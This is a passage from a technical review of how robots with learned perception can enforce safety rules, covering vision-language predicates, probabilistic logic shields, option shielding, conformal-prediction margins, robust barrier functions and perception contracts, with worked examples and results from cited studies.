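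For comparison, the same models also chose actions directly from the images. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over five open models and four variants of each approach.

| Domain | Difficulty | Model answers questions for a planner | Model chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured blocks | Simple | 67% | 22% |
| | Medium | 47% | 6% |
| | Hard | 24% | 1% |
| Simulated household | Simple | 11% | 58% |
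| | Medium | 1% | 27% |
| | Hard | 3% | 18% |

Across all difficulty levels, answering questions for a planner completed 46 per cent of the block tasks but only 5 per cent of the household tasks. Choosing actions directly completed 9 per cent of the block tasks and 34 per cent of the household tasks. The household results are poor even though the simulator gave correct information about objects out of view and put labelled boxes around identical objects.

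Merler and colleagues chose the five models from 21 by their average score across both approaches and both domains. InternVL3.5 38B scored 32 per cent, InternVL3 78B 30 per cent, Qwen3-VL 32B 23 per cent, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemma-3 27B 18 per cent each. These scores depend on both planning and perception, so they don't show which model would be best inside a cost program. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

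Success rates also overstate the problem for a program like the one about knives. A household task can require up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer can make the task impossible. With 99 per cent accuracy and independent errors, all 120 answers would be right only 30 per cent of the time. The knife program needs one answer and one detection, and an error affects only the current step unless the program stores the answer.

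Accuracy on single predicates is more relevant. In the block images, the stronger models were almost perfect at judging whether one block was on another or one column was left of another. In the household, even the strongest models were less than 90 per cent accurate at judging whether an object was next to another, whether it was open and whether the robot could reach it. In one example, a model judged an open sliding window to be closed.

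Two of those three household predicates are mostly geometric. Code could calculate whether objects are next to each other or within reach if it had good position estimates, which would leave only "open" for the model. Tabbara and colleagues' tests also support calculating geometry in code, since their vision-language models often couldn't tell which object was closest to the gripper.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering didn't help consistently. The success rate fell from 47 to 44 per cent with blocks and rose from 4 to 6 per cent in the household. Reminding the models of answers that had led to a failed action also made little difference.

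### When the answer is "unknown"

A hot pan can look exactly like a cold one, so an image doesn't always show whether a predicate is true. Athalye and colleagues let their model output "true", "false" or "unknown", and then treat "unknown" as "false". Classical planners similarly treat any statement missing from the scene description as false.

For planning, this default is often sensible. If the model can't tell whether the table is clear, the robot assumes that it isn't and may go and clear it. In a cost program, the effect depends on what the predicate reports:

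| Predicate | What it reports | If "unknown" becomes "false" | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pan is hot | A hazard | The program treats the pan as cold | Missed violation |
| The pan is cool | A safeguard | The program treats the pan as hot | False alarm |
| The robot is holding a knife | A hazard | The program treats the gripper as harmless | Missed violation |
| The blade is covered | A safeguard | The program treats the blade as bare | False alarm |

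The first two rows concern the same fact. If a language model wrote `is_hot(pan)` instead of `is_cool(pan)`, a cautious program would become a dangerous one, yet both versions would pass every test in a simulator where the answer is always known.

To find out which kind a predicate is, a reviewer can change its value from false to true and see whether the cost can rise. If it can, the predicate reports a hazard, and "unknown" should count as true. If the cost can only fall, "unknown" should count as false. If `ask` returned one of the three words, the knife program would need this change:

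```python
    if ask(view, "Is the robot holding a knife?") == "false":
        return 0.0
```

An unknown object now counts as a knife, but the robot can still move because the program adds no penalty until somebody is within 1 m.

The person detector has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. The detector returns an empty list both when nobody is there and when somebody is standing behind the camera. Code can distinguish some of these cases by using geometry to check whether the camera covers all the space within 1 m of the gripper. If part of that space is out of view, the program can treat an empty list as unknown.

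Another response to uncertainty about a predicate is to look again. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) describes a planner for a simulated table. When its confidence in a predicate is low, the planner moves in for a closer look or pushes an obstacle aside. Wu and Yu report that this improved success rates by 4.7 to 10 per cent. A robot with an unidentified object in its gripper could turn the object towards the camera before going near anyone.

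None of this helps if the model answers "false" with a knife in full view.

### How errors combine

The knife program charges a cost only if both learned calls succeed. Suppose the model recognises 90 per cent of knives and the detector finds 90 per cent of people. If the errors are independent and the distances are accurate, the program catches

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

of the violations. A robot with a measured cost of 25 and no false alarms would have a true cost of about 31.

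The errors may not be independent, since a dark room makes both knives and people harder to recognise. This dependence helps slightly when a rule needs both predicates. The program would catch 90 per cent of violations if the two models always failed together, and 80 per cent if they never did. But with this dependence, the misses would be concentrated in dark rooms, where a policy could learn to break the rule.

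Requiring both predicates also reduces false alarms. If the model mistakes 5 per cent of spatulas for knives, the program raises an alarm only when a person is also nearby.

With "or", the effects are reversed. Suppose the rule covers any object that is sharp or hot, and a separate model checks each property, with independent errors. If each model detects its property 90 per cent of the time, the program catches 99 per cent of hot knives, because either detection is enough. For a cold knife, only the sharpness model can make a correct detection. A harmless object is flagged if either model makes a false detection, so two false-detection rates of 5 per cent combine to nearly 10 per cent.

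Negation swaps the two kinds of error. Suppose the household allows covered knives, so the condition becomes "knife, and near a person, and not covered". If the model fails to detect a cover, the program raises a false alarm, and if it detects a cover that isn't there, the program misses a violation. A 5 per cent chance of detecting a nonexistent cover lowers the share of violations caught from 81 to 77 per cent.

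The designer needs different error rates for different predicates, because overall accuracy doesn't separate missed detections from false ones. For "the robot is holding a knife", the designer needs to know how often the model misses a knife, and for "the blade is covered", how often it reports a cover on a bare blade.

The cut-off that turns a model's score into yes or no should also differ between predicates. Wu and Yu found that a single cut-off for all their spatial relations gave an F1 score of 0.28, while separate cut-offs raised it to 0.68. F1 treats misses and false detections alike, but a safety rule would usually need a lower cut-off than the one that maximizes F1 when detecting a hazard, and a higher one when detecting a safeguard.

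### Carrying probabilities through the rule

A cut-off also discards the model's uncertainty, as the Naive method did with events in the kitchen rule. *Probabilistic logic shields* avoid this by keeping the probabilities and applying the rule to them. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, wrote their rules in ProbLog, a programming language in which each fact can have a probability. The knife rule might look like this:

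```prolog
0.8::act(forward); 0.2::act(wait).          % the policy's preferences
0.9::knife.                                 % LEARNED: vision-language model
0.8::person_ahead.                          % LEARNED: detector
unsafe :- act(forward), knife, person_ahead.
safe :- not(unsafe).
```

Here `person_ahead` means that moving forward would bring the gripper within 1 m of somebody. ProbLog treats the two learned facts as independent, so moving forward breaks the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and is safe with probability 0.28. Waiting is safe with probability 1.

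The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\;\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\;\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

| Action | Before the shield | Probability of being safe | Product | After the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.224 | 0.53 |
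| Wait | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.47 |

The probability of breaking the rule at this step falls from 58 to 38 per cent, but the robot still moves forward more than half the time. A conventional shield with a cut-off of 0.5 would treat both facts as true and block the action completely. For a knife, a designer might want both methods, with reweighting for small risks and a hard limit on large ones.

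Reweighting has an advantage during training. The shielded probabilities are a smooth function of the policy's own, so the learning algorithm can work through the shield and adjust the policy to it. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty to the training objective, equal to a weight α times

$$-\log \sum_a P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\;\pi^{+}(a \mid s).$$

The penalty is zero when the shielded policy is certain to be safe and grows as its safety becomes less certain. Over time, the policy should therefore learn to prefer waiting even before the shield intervenes. With a conventional shield, the learner receives no signal about which of its proposed actions the shield rejected.

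### The tests with noisy sensors

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simple games. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid and must avoid fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, a car must stay off the grass. The shields received either exact readings from the game or the output of small image networks that were over 99 per cent accurate. The table shows violations during training, averaged over five runs, with a separate scale for each game on which lower values are safer.

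| Task | No shield | Yes-or-no shield, exact and noisy | Probabilistic shield, exact and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.01 |
| Stars with random slips | 0.89 | 0.58, 0.59 | 0.42, 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74, 0.72 | 0.65, 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62, 0.67 | 0.58, 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smooth track | 0.60 | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.21, 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curly track | 0.55 | 0.67, 0.51 | 0.17, 0.17 |

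The probabilistic shield was clearly safer overall, and its agents earned similar or slightly higher rewards on average. But the results show little about how well it handles noise, because noise made neither shield less safe and the gap between them was just as large without it. Averaged over the six tasks, the yes-or-no shield scored 0.58 with exact readings and 0.55 with noisy ones, while the probabilistic shield scored 0.34 and 0.33.

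The gap therefore probably comes from the training method. With noisy sensors, the average was 0.49 with reweighting alone, 0.55 with the penalty alone and 0.33 with both. The penalty needs the right weight, because with α set to 5 the average rose to 0.60 and the agents earned much less reward. Yang and colleagues chose the weight for each task that gave the fewest violations, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should.

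In Car Racing, the sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's momentum, so the rule can allow an action that takes the car off the track a moment later. On the smooth track, the yes-or-no shield did worse than no shield, even with exact readings. The penalty alone did better than reweighting alone in this game.

A test at the much higher error rates that Tabbara and colleagues found in vision-language models would be more informative. If a model answered only "yes" or "no", the shield would receive only zeros and ones and lose the benefit of keeping probabilities.

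### When the probabilities are wrong

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. When it gives a 90 per cent chance of a knife, there should be a knife about 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a detector can be right 99 per cent of the time and still be far too confident when it is wrong.

Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original. Writing P for the probability that an action is safe, the proof comes down to

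$$\frac{\sum_a \pi(a)\,P(a)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,P(a)} \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,P(a).$$

The left side is the safety of the shielded policy, and the right side is the safety of the original policy. The inequality holds even if the probabilities are wrong, because both sides use the shield's own estimates.

Suppose a robot carrying a knife is equally likely to take either of two corridors. A person is standing in shadow in the left one, but the detector assigns only a 10 per cent chance that anyone is there. The right corridor contains only a coat stand, to which the detector assigns a 60 per cent chance of being a person. The shield therefore calculates that the left corridor is 90 per cent safe and the right one 40 per cent safe, and raises the probability of going left from 50 to 69 per cent. The estimated probability of a safe choice rises from 65 to 75 per cent, but the true probability falls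 from 50 to 31 per cent because the person is in the left corridor.

Training would make this worse, because the penalty uses the same estimates and would push the policy toward the left corridor. Wu and Yu report a similar problem in planning, where poor calibration invalidates their theoretical bounds on how quickly the planner converges.

Designers can check calibration by collecting cases where the detector gave roughly the same probability and counting how often it was right. As with recall, they need to do this separately for each predicate and in the situations the trained policy visits.

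Even if each predicate is perfectly calibrated, the combined probability can be wrong, because ProbLog multiplies the probabilities as if the facts were independent. If people in this kitchen are nearby mostly when somebody is using a knife, the chance of both together is higher than the product, and the shield underestimates the risk. A designer who notices the dependence can add it to the program.

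### Shielding several steps at once

Most of Yang and colleagues' shields look only one step ahead. In Pacman, looking further ahead reduced violations from 0.82 for one step to 0.65 for two and 0.57 for three. But the time to evaluate the rule rose from 0.01 seconds for one step to 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four, which is too slow for a moving robot.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this by shielding whole manoeuvres, which reinforcement learning researchers call options. "Drive to the next junction on the left" is one option, even if it takes 20 steps. The probability that an option o is safe from state s is the expected product of the probabilities for its steps:

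$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where T is the number of steps. Three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 1 and 0.8 give 0.72. The shield then reweights options with the same formula it uses for single actions.

The shield needs this number before the option begins, when it can't yet apply the rule to later steps, so a critic learns to predict it from experience. After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option. If the option has just ended, the second factor is 1. The algorithm therefore evaluates the rule only once per step, however long the option is.

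Ascari and colleagues tested this in LogiCity, a simulated town on a grid. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding pedestrians, who stood on the shortest route during school hours. On the larger map it also had to avoid a military zone. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30 per cent chance at each step of repeating its last move, as if it couldn't brake in time.

On the smaller map, shielding options led to 98 per cent fewer violations than shielding single steps when the critic was trained beforehand, and 75 per cent fewer when it learned along with the policy. On the larger map, the agent with single-step shielding never learned to reach the goal. Compared with an agent that used the same options and a Lagrange multiplier, the option shield cut violations by 83 per cent when the critic learned along with the policy, and almost eliminated them when the critic was trained beforehand.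 A robot would still have to gather experience to train its critic beforehand, and could break the rule while doing so.

Ascari and colleagues assumed that their hand-written rules were correct and the sensor readings free of noise. With a real detector, small errors would multiply along with the true risks. Suppose the detector gives every empty square a 2 per cent chance of containing a pedestrian. A safe detour of 40 steps would have an estimated safety of 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. A five-step route past a real pedestrian, whom the detector gives only a 50 per cent chance of being there, would have an estimated safety of 0.98⁴ × 0.5, or about 46 per cent, so the shield would slightly favour it.

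## What can be guaranteed when the detector is imperfect?

A shield that multiplies probabilities is only as reliable as the probabilities it receives. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, doesn't require the detector to estimate its own accuracy correctly. It uses the detector's errors in scenes where the true positions were measured to calculate a safety margin with a stated failure rate.

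### From past errors to a margin

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, applied the method to a robot that has to cross a room without hitting the chairs. Their detector draws a 3D box around each chair, and the margin makes the boxes larger. It works as follows:

1. Collect a set of calibration environments, such as furnished rooms, and record the true box of every object in them.
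2. Run the detector from many viewpoints in each environment. Find the smallest distance q such that moving every face of every detected box outwards by q encloses all the true boxes, whatever the viewpoint. This is the environment's score.
3. Sort the scores and choose a high one as the margin.
4. On the robot, enlarge every detected box by that margin.

In symbols, the score of environment i is

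$$U_i = \min\{\,q : A_i \subseteq B_{s,i} + q \ \text{ for every viewpoint } s\,\},$$

where A is the space inside the true boxes, B is the space inside the boxes detected from viewpoint s, and adding q means moving every face outwards by q. From most viewpoints, the box around a paint tin might need only 4 cm. If a single view through a gap in the shelves puts the box 30 cm to one side, the whole environment scores 0.30 m.

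Suppose a designer calibrates on 99 warehouse layouts and accepts a failure rate of 10 per cent. The margin is then the 90th smallest score. If the next layout comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 layouts. The probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99 is therefore 90 per cent. In general, with N environments and a failure rate of ε, the margin is the score in place

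$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest.

This calculation doesn't assume that errors are Gaussian or average zero, so a constant bias produces higher scores and a wider margin. It needs enough environments, because k can't be larger than N. A failure rate of 10 per cent requires at least nine environments, 1 per cent requires 99, and 0.1 per cent requires 999. With the minimum number, the margin is the highest score in the set.

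The cost program then measures distance to the enlarged boxes:

```python
def cost(robot, boxes, q, limit=0.3):
    gaps = [np.linalg.norm(np.maximum(0, np.maximum(low - q - robot,

robot - high - q)))
            for low, high in boxes]       # opposite corners of each detected box
    return float(min(gaps, default=np.inf) < limit)
```

If the enlarged boxes enclose the tin, the measured distance can't exceed the true distance to the tin, so the program may raise false alarms but can't miss a violation. PROCO's thresholds, which a language model tuned until they flagged enough safe samples, have no comparable failure rate.

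### What the failure rate covers

The 10 per cent is a share of environments, not steps. In a layout where the enlarged boxes fail to enclose the tin, the program could miss every violation in the episode. With 1,000 steps per episode, missed violations could add up to 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the expected true cost, four times a budget of 25. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, they could add at most 10, so a budget of 15 on measured cost would keep the expected true cost within 25. To reach that rate, the designer would need at least 99 layouts, and the margin added to the boxes would probably be very wide.

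The 10 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. The designer has only one set, which may contain unusually easy layouts. With 99 layouts and the 90th smallest score, the true failure rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and it is above 18 per cent for one set in a hundred.

Dixit and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, which holds for the particular calibration set with a probability of 99 per cent. The share of new environments that the margin covers follows a known distribution,

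$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; N+1-k),$$

so the designer can raise k until 99 per cent of this distribution lies above the target. For 99 layouts and a target of 90 per cent, that means using the 96th smallest score instead of the 90th.

Because each score comes from the worst viewpoint, the guarantee doesn't depend on the robot's route. A policy that drifts towards the detector's blind spots during training would lower recall in an ordinary test, but here the scores already include those viewpoints. Nobody can test every viewpoint in practice, so Dixit and colleagues used 2,000 fixed positions per room and had the planner build its routes from them. A reinforcement learning policy can stop anywhere, so its designer would have to sample positions densely enough that the error hardly changes from one to the next.

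### Tests with chairs

For the simulated tests, Dixit and colleagues calibrated 3DETR, an existing detector, on 400 rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs. They allowed failures in at most 15 per cent of rooms and obtained a margin of 0.75 m. In 100 new rooms, the robot had no collisions.

For comparison, they calibrated a second margin on the average viewpoint instead of the worst one. This margin was only 0.05 m, because the detector does well from most positions. With it, the robot treated part of a chair as free space at some point in 54 per cent of trials, and it hit a chair in 14 per cent. Both margins came from conformal prediction, so the difference in results came from the choice of what to count as a failure.

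With the average-based margin, the share of trials with such an error rose from 54 to 64 per cent when the planner put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal, although collisions fell to 2 per cent. With the worst-case margin, the same change raised the share from 0 to 2 per cent, and there were still no collisions.

A margin of 0.75 m on every side turns a chair 0.5 m wide into an obstacle 2 m wide. The software reduces this blocked area by combining views. If the enlarged boxes from two viewpoints both contain the chair, the chair must lie where they overlap, so the software keeps only the overlap as occupied space. After a few views, the blocked area shrinks enough for the robot to pass. This works only while the chair stays still, and if the box from even one view fails to contain the whole chair, the software will treat part of the chair as free space from then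 on.

Even so, the robot reached its goal slightly less often with calibrated detection than with uncalibrated detection. Retraining the detector on some of the rooms before calibrating could help, but it left fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 rooms for retraining and 200 for calibration, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached the goal in 94 per cent of trials. With 300 and 100, the margin rose to 0.93 m and success fell to 76 per cent.

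A four-legged robot crossed a real room with 30 different arrangements of chairs, using a margin of 0.73 m calibrated in simulation. It stayed safe in 90 per cent of trials, above the guaranteed 85 per cent, and its paths were about as long as those of the comparison method. With the average-based margin, now 0.02 m, it hit a chair in half the trials.

That is a clear improvement, but 27 safe trials out of 30 are compatible with a true safety rate from about 73 to 98 per cent. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to this test, because the calibration rooms were simulated and had up to five chairs, while the real ones had between four and eight.

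The margin would also restrict where the robot could go in a warehouse. Adding the 0.73 m margin to the rule's 0.3 m would keep the robot 1.03 m from the detected edge of any hazard. In an aisle with hazards on both sides, the robot would need more than 2 m between them to pass without a measured violation, at least until it had combined several views.

### Barrier functions with a bounded error

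Enlarged boxes make the measured cost cautious, but the robot still has to act on it in time. A control barrier function, the tool behind the laptop filter of Brunke and colleagues, limits how quickly the robot may approach a violation. It is a function h of the state that is positive where the rule holds and zero at the limit. For the paint tin, h is the distance minus 0.3 m. An action u is acceptable in state x if

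$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

Suppose α(h) equals h per second. A robot 0.8 m from the tin has an h of 0.5 m and may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. At 0.4 m the limit drops to 0.1 m/s, and at 0.3 m the robot may not approach at all. If a filter enforces this limit and the equations of motion are right, a robot that starts at least 0.3 m from the tin stays at least that far away.

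The filter needs the true state, and Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out what to do when it has only an estimate. If the estimate x̂ is never wrong by more than ε, the condition becomes

$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \epsilon\,\big(L_1 + L_2 + L_3\lVert u\rVert\big) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x)).$$

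The three constants measure how sensitive the calculation is to errors in the state. L₁ applies to the part of ḣ that the robot's action doesn't affect, L₂ to α(h), and L₃ to the effect of the action. Multiplying them by ε gives the maximum amount by which the error could distort the condition, and the filter subtracts this amount in advance.

For a robot that drives straight at the tin and controls its own speed, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is 1 per second. An error of up to 0.1 m lowers the permitted speed at a measured distance of 0.5 m from 0.2 to 0.1 m/s. In this case, the robust condition is the same as an ordinary safety margin of 0.1 m. If the robot can move in any direction across the floor, the direction of the tin is also uncertain, so L₃ is positive and the condition restricts forceful actions more than gentle ones.

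If the error is large enough, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. The 2020 paper derives the largest error for which such an action is certain to exist in each state. In practice, designers often let the filter violate the condition, at a penalty, when no action satisfies it. This keeps the software running but gives up the strict guarantee.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to keep its tilt and rate of tilt within limits. In the first test, the measured tilt was always wrong by 0.2, the largest error the robust filter was designed to handle. An ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe region, while the robust filter kept it inside.

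In the second test, a model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a camera. The ordinary filter failed again, and the robust one kept the Segway safe. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, just above the filter's assumed bound of 0.2. This did no harm, but it shows how hard it is to be certain of an error bound for a learned model. The researchers also estimated the sensitivity constants from a grid of states instead of proving them, and didn't test the filter on a physical Segway.

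### Errors far from the training data

A learned model's error usually has a bound only near the situations in its training data. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) give such a bound in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*. If the model's error on its training examples is at most R, and the error grows by at most S for every metre the robot moves away from the nearest example, then the error at a distance of D metres is at most R + SD. This bound holds only within a certain radius of the examples.

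This creates a circular problem. The robot's perception is reliable only while it stays near familiar states, but perception errors push it away from them. Suppose an error of 1 cm can push the robot up to Φ cm off its route. If the route itself lies within D of the training data, combining the two effects gives

$$\text{error} \le \frac{R + SD}{1 - S\Phi},$$

as long as SΦ is less than 1 and the robot stays within the radius.

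For example, suppose R is 2 cm, S is 0.2 and D is 10 cm. If Φ is 2, the error stays below about 7 cm. If Φ is 4, the bound rises to 20 cm, and if Φ is 5, there is no bound. A controller that reacts less strongly to each reading can therefore make the same detector safer, although it may follow the route less closely.

In a driving simulator, controllers designed in the usual way drifted away from the training images until perception failed, and then the controllers failed too. Controllers that satisfied the bound stayed close to the training data. The network that estimated the car's position needed about 30,000 training examples around a single route. The proof covers only machines with known linear equations of motion.

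The result matters for any policy that keeps learning, because exploration deliberately takes the robot to unfamiliar states, where an error bound from the old recordings may no longer apply. The 2020 paper also offers a way to plan data collection. One term in its error model shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training examples, so halving that term takes four times as many examples. Designers should therefore collect the most data in states where the robot can tolerate the least error.

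### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A camera is much less reliable in fog than in sunshine, but a single bound treats all its readings as equally unreliable. A perception contract can reflect such differences by giving, for each true state, the set of readings that the perception software might produce within a stated range of conditions. Every actual reading must fall inside the set for its true state, and the controller must keep the system safe whichever reading in that set it receives.

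The contract gives the readings that each true state could produce, but a robot has only the reading. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the contract in reverse. Its software finds all the states that could have produced a given reading, picks the riskiest, and has the controller act as if that state were the true one.

The same idea would work in a cost program, although they didn't test it there. If y is the reading and M⁻¹(y) is the set of states that could have produced it, the program would return

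$$\hat c(y) = \max_{s \,\in\, M^{-1}(y)} c(s).$$

Suppose the detector estimates that the tin is 0.35 m away, and the contract allows that reading for true distances between 0.27 and 0.40 m. The program would use 0.27 m and assign a nonzero cost. In better light, the range might be 0.33 to 0.37 m, and the same reading would result in zero cost.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe if the contract holds and if any action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the less risky ones. The second condition suits a car following another car, because braking hard enough for a gap of 10 m is also enough for a gap of 15 m. It suits lane keeping less well, because a car at the left edge of its lane and a car at the right edge are equally at risk but need to steer in opposite directions. A robot between two tins of paint would have the same problem.

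Tests of the method used the CARLA driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. With exact positions, all 54 were safe. With learned perception, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and added an average of 2.8 per cent to the time taken.

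In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the set of states that the software considered possible. The researchers had learned this set from 5,000 examples with a neural network that gives a range of answers, and it contained the true state for only 91.2 per cent of test data. The contract is therefore an estimate, but the theorem holds only if it is exact. A drive involves hundreds of readings, so the contract probably failed at times in the successful runs too, without serious consequences. The 33 recoveries are encouraging, but the theorem didn't guarantee them.

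The number of failures also varied by controller. Nine of the 12 involved one steering controller, three involved a second, and none involved the third. The controllers may have taken the car into different states, some of which had few training examples.

### Combining the methods

A barrier function needs a bound on the error, and conformal prediction can supply one that holds with a stated probability. Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) combine the two in *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*. They fit an ellipsoid to the sensor's points on each obstacle, enlarge it by a conformal factor and use the result in a barrier function. With 5,000 calibration samples and a target of 95 per cent, each axis grew by about 16 per cent.

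Each enlarged obstacle rules out some actions, and several together can rule out all of them. The controller therefore measures the size of the set of acceptable actions and avoids situations where that set would be empty. In simulation, the full method succeeded in 96.1 per cent of trials, compared with 90.7 per cent without the enlargement and 94.6 per cent without the check for remaining actions.

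The 95 per cent applies to one obstacle at a time. With five obstacles and independent errors, the chance that all five ellipsoids are large enough is about 77 per cent. Scoring whole environments, as in *Perceive With Confidence*, avoids this problem because an environment counts as a failure if even one object is badly detected.

*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) extends the margin to moving obstacles. Its simulated robot, which balances on a ball, predicts where each obstacle will be and surrounds the prediction with a circle whose radius is based on past prediction errors. The robot had no collisions in 30 random crossings with this method, but had some when it assumed that obstacles moved at constant velocity and used no margin. In an endless run among three wandering obstacles, the method made collisions less frequent but did not eliminate them.

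### What each guarantee assumes

| Guarantee | What has to be true of perception | What has to be true of the robot and its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged boxes | New environments come from the same source as the calibration environments | Obstacles stay still, and the planner enters only space it knows to be free |
| Measurement-robust barrier function | The error never exceeds a known bound, and each reading corresponds to exactly one state | The equations of motion are right, and an acceptable action exists |
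| Staying near the training data | The error grows at a limited rate near the data | The equations of motion are known and linear, and the route stays close to the data |
| Perception contract | Every reading falls inside the contract's set | An action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in the others |

The first assumption can fail without any visible sign. If someone replaces the warehouse's lamps, the robot keeps using a margin based on scores from the old lighting. A designer who retrains the detector also has to calculate new scores from environments not used in the retraining.

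Enclosing an obstacle in a box doesn't stop a robot from driving into it, so the robot also needs a good planner. Dixit and colleagues used one that rejects any state from which a collision would be unavoidable. A policy trained with a cost budget doesn't give the same protection, because the budget permits some violations and the robot may be moving too fast to stop when the cost appears. For such a policy, the boxes guarantee only that the program counts the violations correctly.

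None of these methods catches a translation error, such as a limit of 0.03 m instead of 0.3 m.

### Objects without a box

During calibration, the score accounts for objects that the detector misses altogether. If the detector finds one tin and misses another 2 m away, the first tin's box has to grow until it encloses both, so the layout scores about 2 m. If the detector finds nothing, no enlargement is enough and the score is infinite. When the margin is the 90th smallest of 99 layout scores, it stays finite with up to nine infinite scores. With ten, the margin is infinite, which means this detector can't meet the target. Discarding those layouts as outliers would give a usable margin but lose the guarantee.

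On the robot, no margin helps if the detector draws no box around the tin. Such cases belong to the 10 per cent of layouts in which the guarantee allows a failure.

Dixit and colleagues leave objects hidden from the camera out of the scores. They rely instead on the planner, which treats space the camera hasn't seen as unknown and avoids it. A cost program would need its own check for unseen space, as in the knife example.

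The designer should also calculate the scores from the boxes that the program uses, so that a mislabelled object counts as a missed one. Suppose the detector draws a perfect box around the paint tin but labels it a bucket. A test that compares only boxes would count this as a success, but a program that looks for paint tins would ignore the box. Dixit and colleagues leave uncertainty about labels to future work.

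A rule about hot pans requires knowing whether a pan is hot, as well as labeling it correctly. A guarantee that the box encloses the pan doesn't cover the pan's temperature, and enlarging the box can't correct a mistake about whether the pan is hot.

Conformal prediction could calibrate that answer separately. The designer would photograph 99 pans known to be hot, record the model's score for each and take the tenth lowest score as the cut-off. If the robot then treated every pan scoring at or above the cut-off as hot, it would miss at most 10 per cent of hot pans on average. But if hot and cold pans look the same to the camera, they will get similar scores, and the robot will also treat about 90 per cent of cold pans as hot. The guarantee would still hold, but the robot could do little cooking without a thermometer to tell the pans apart.
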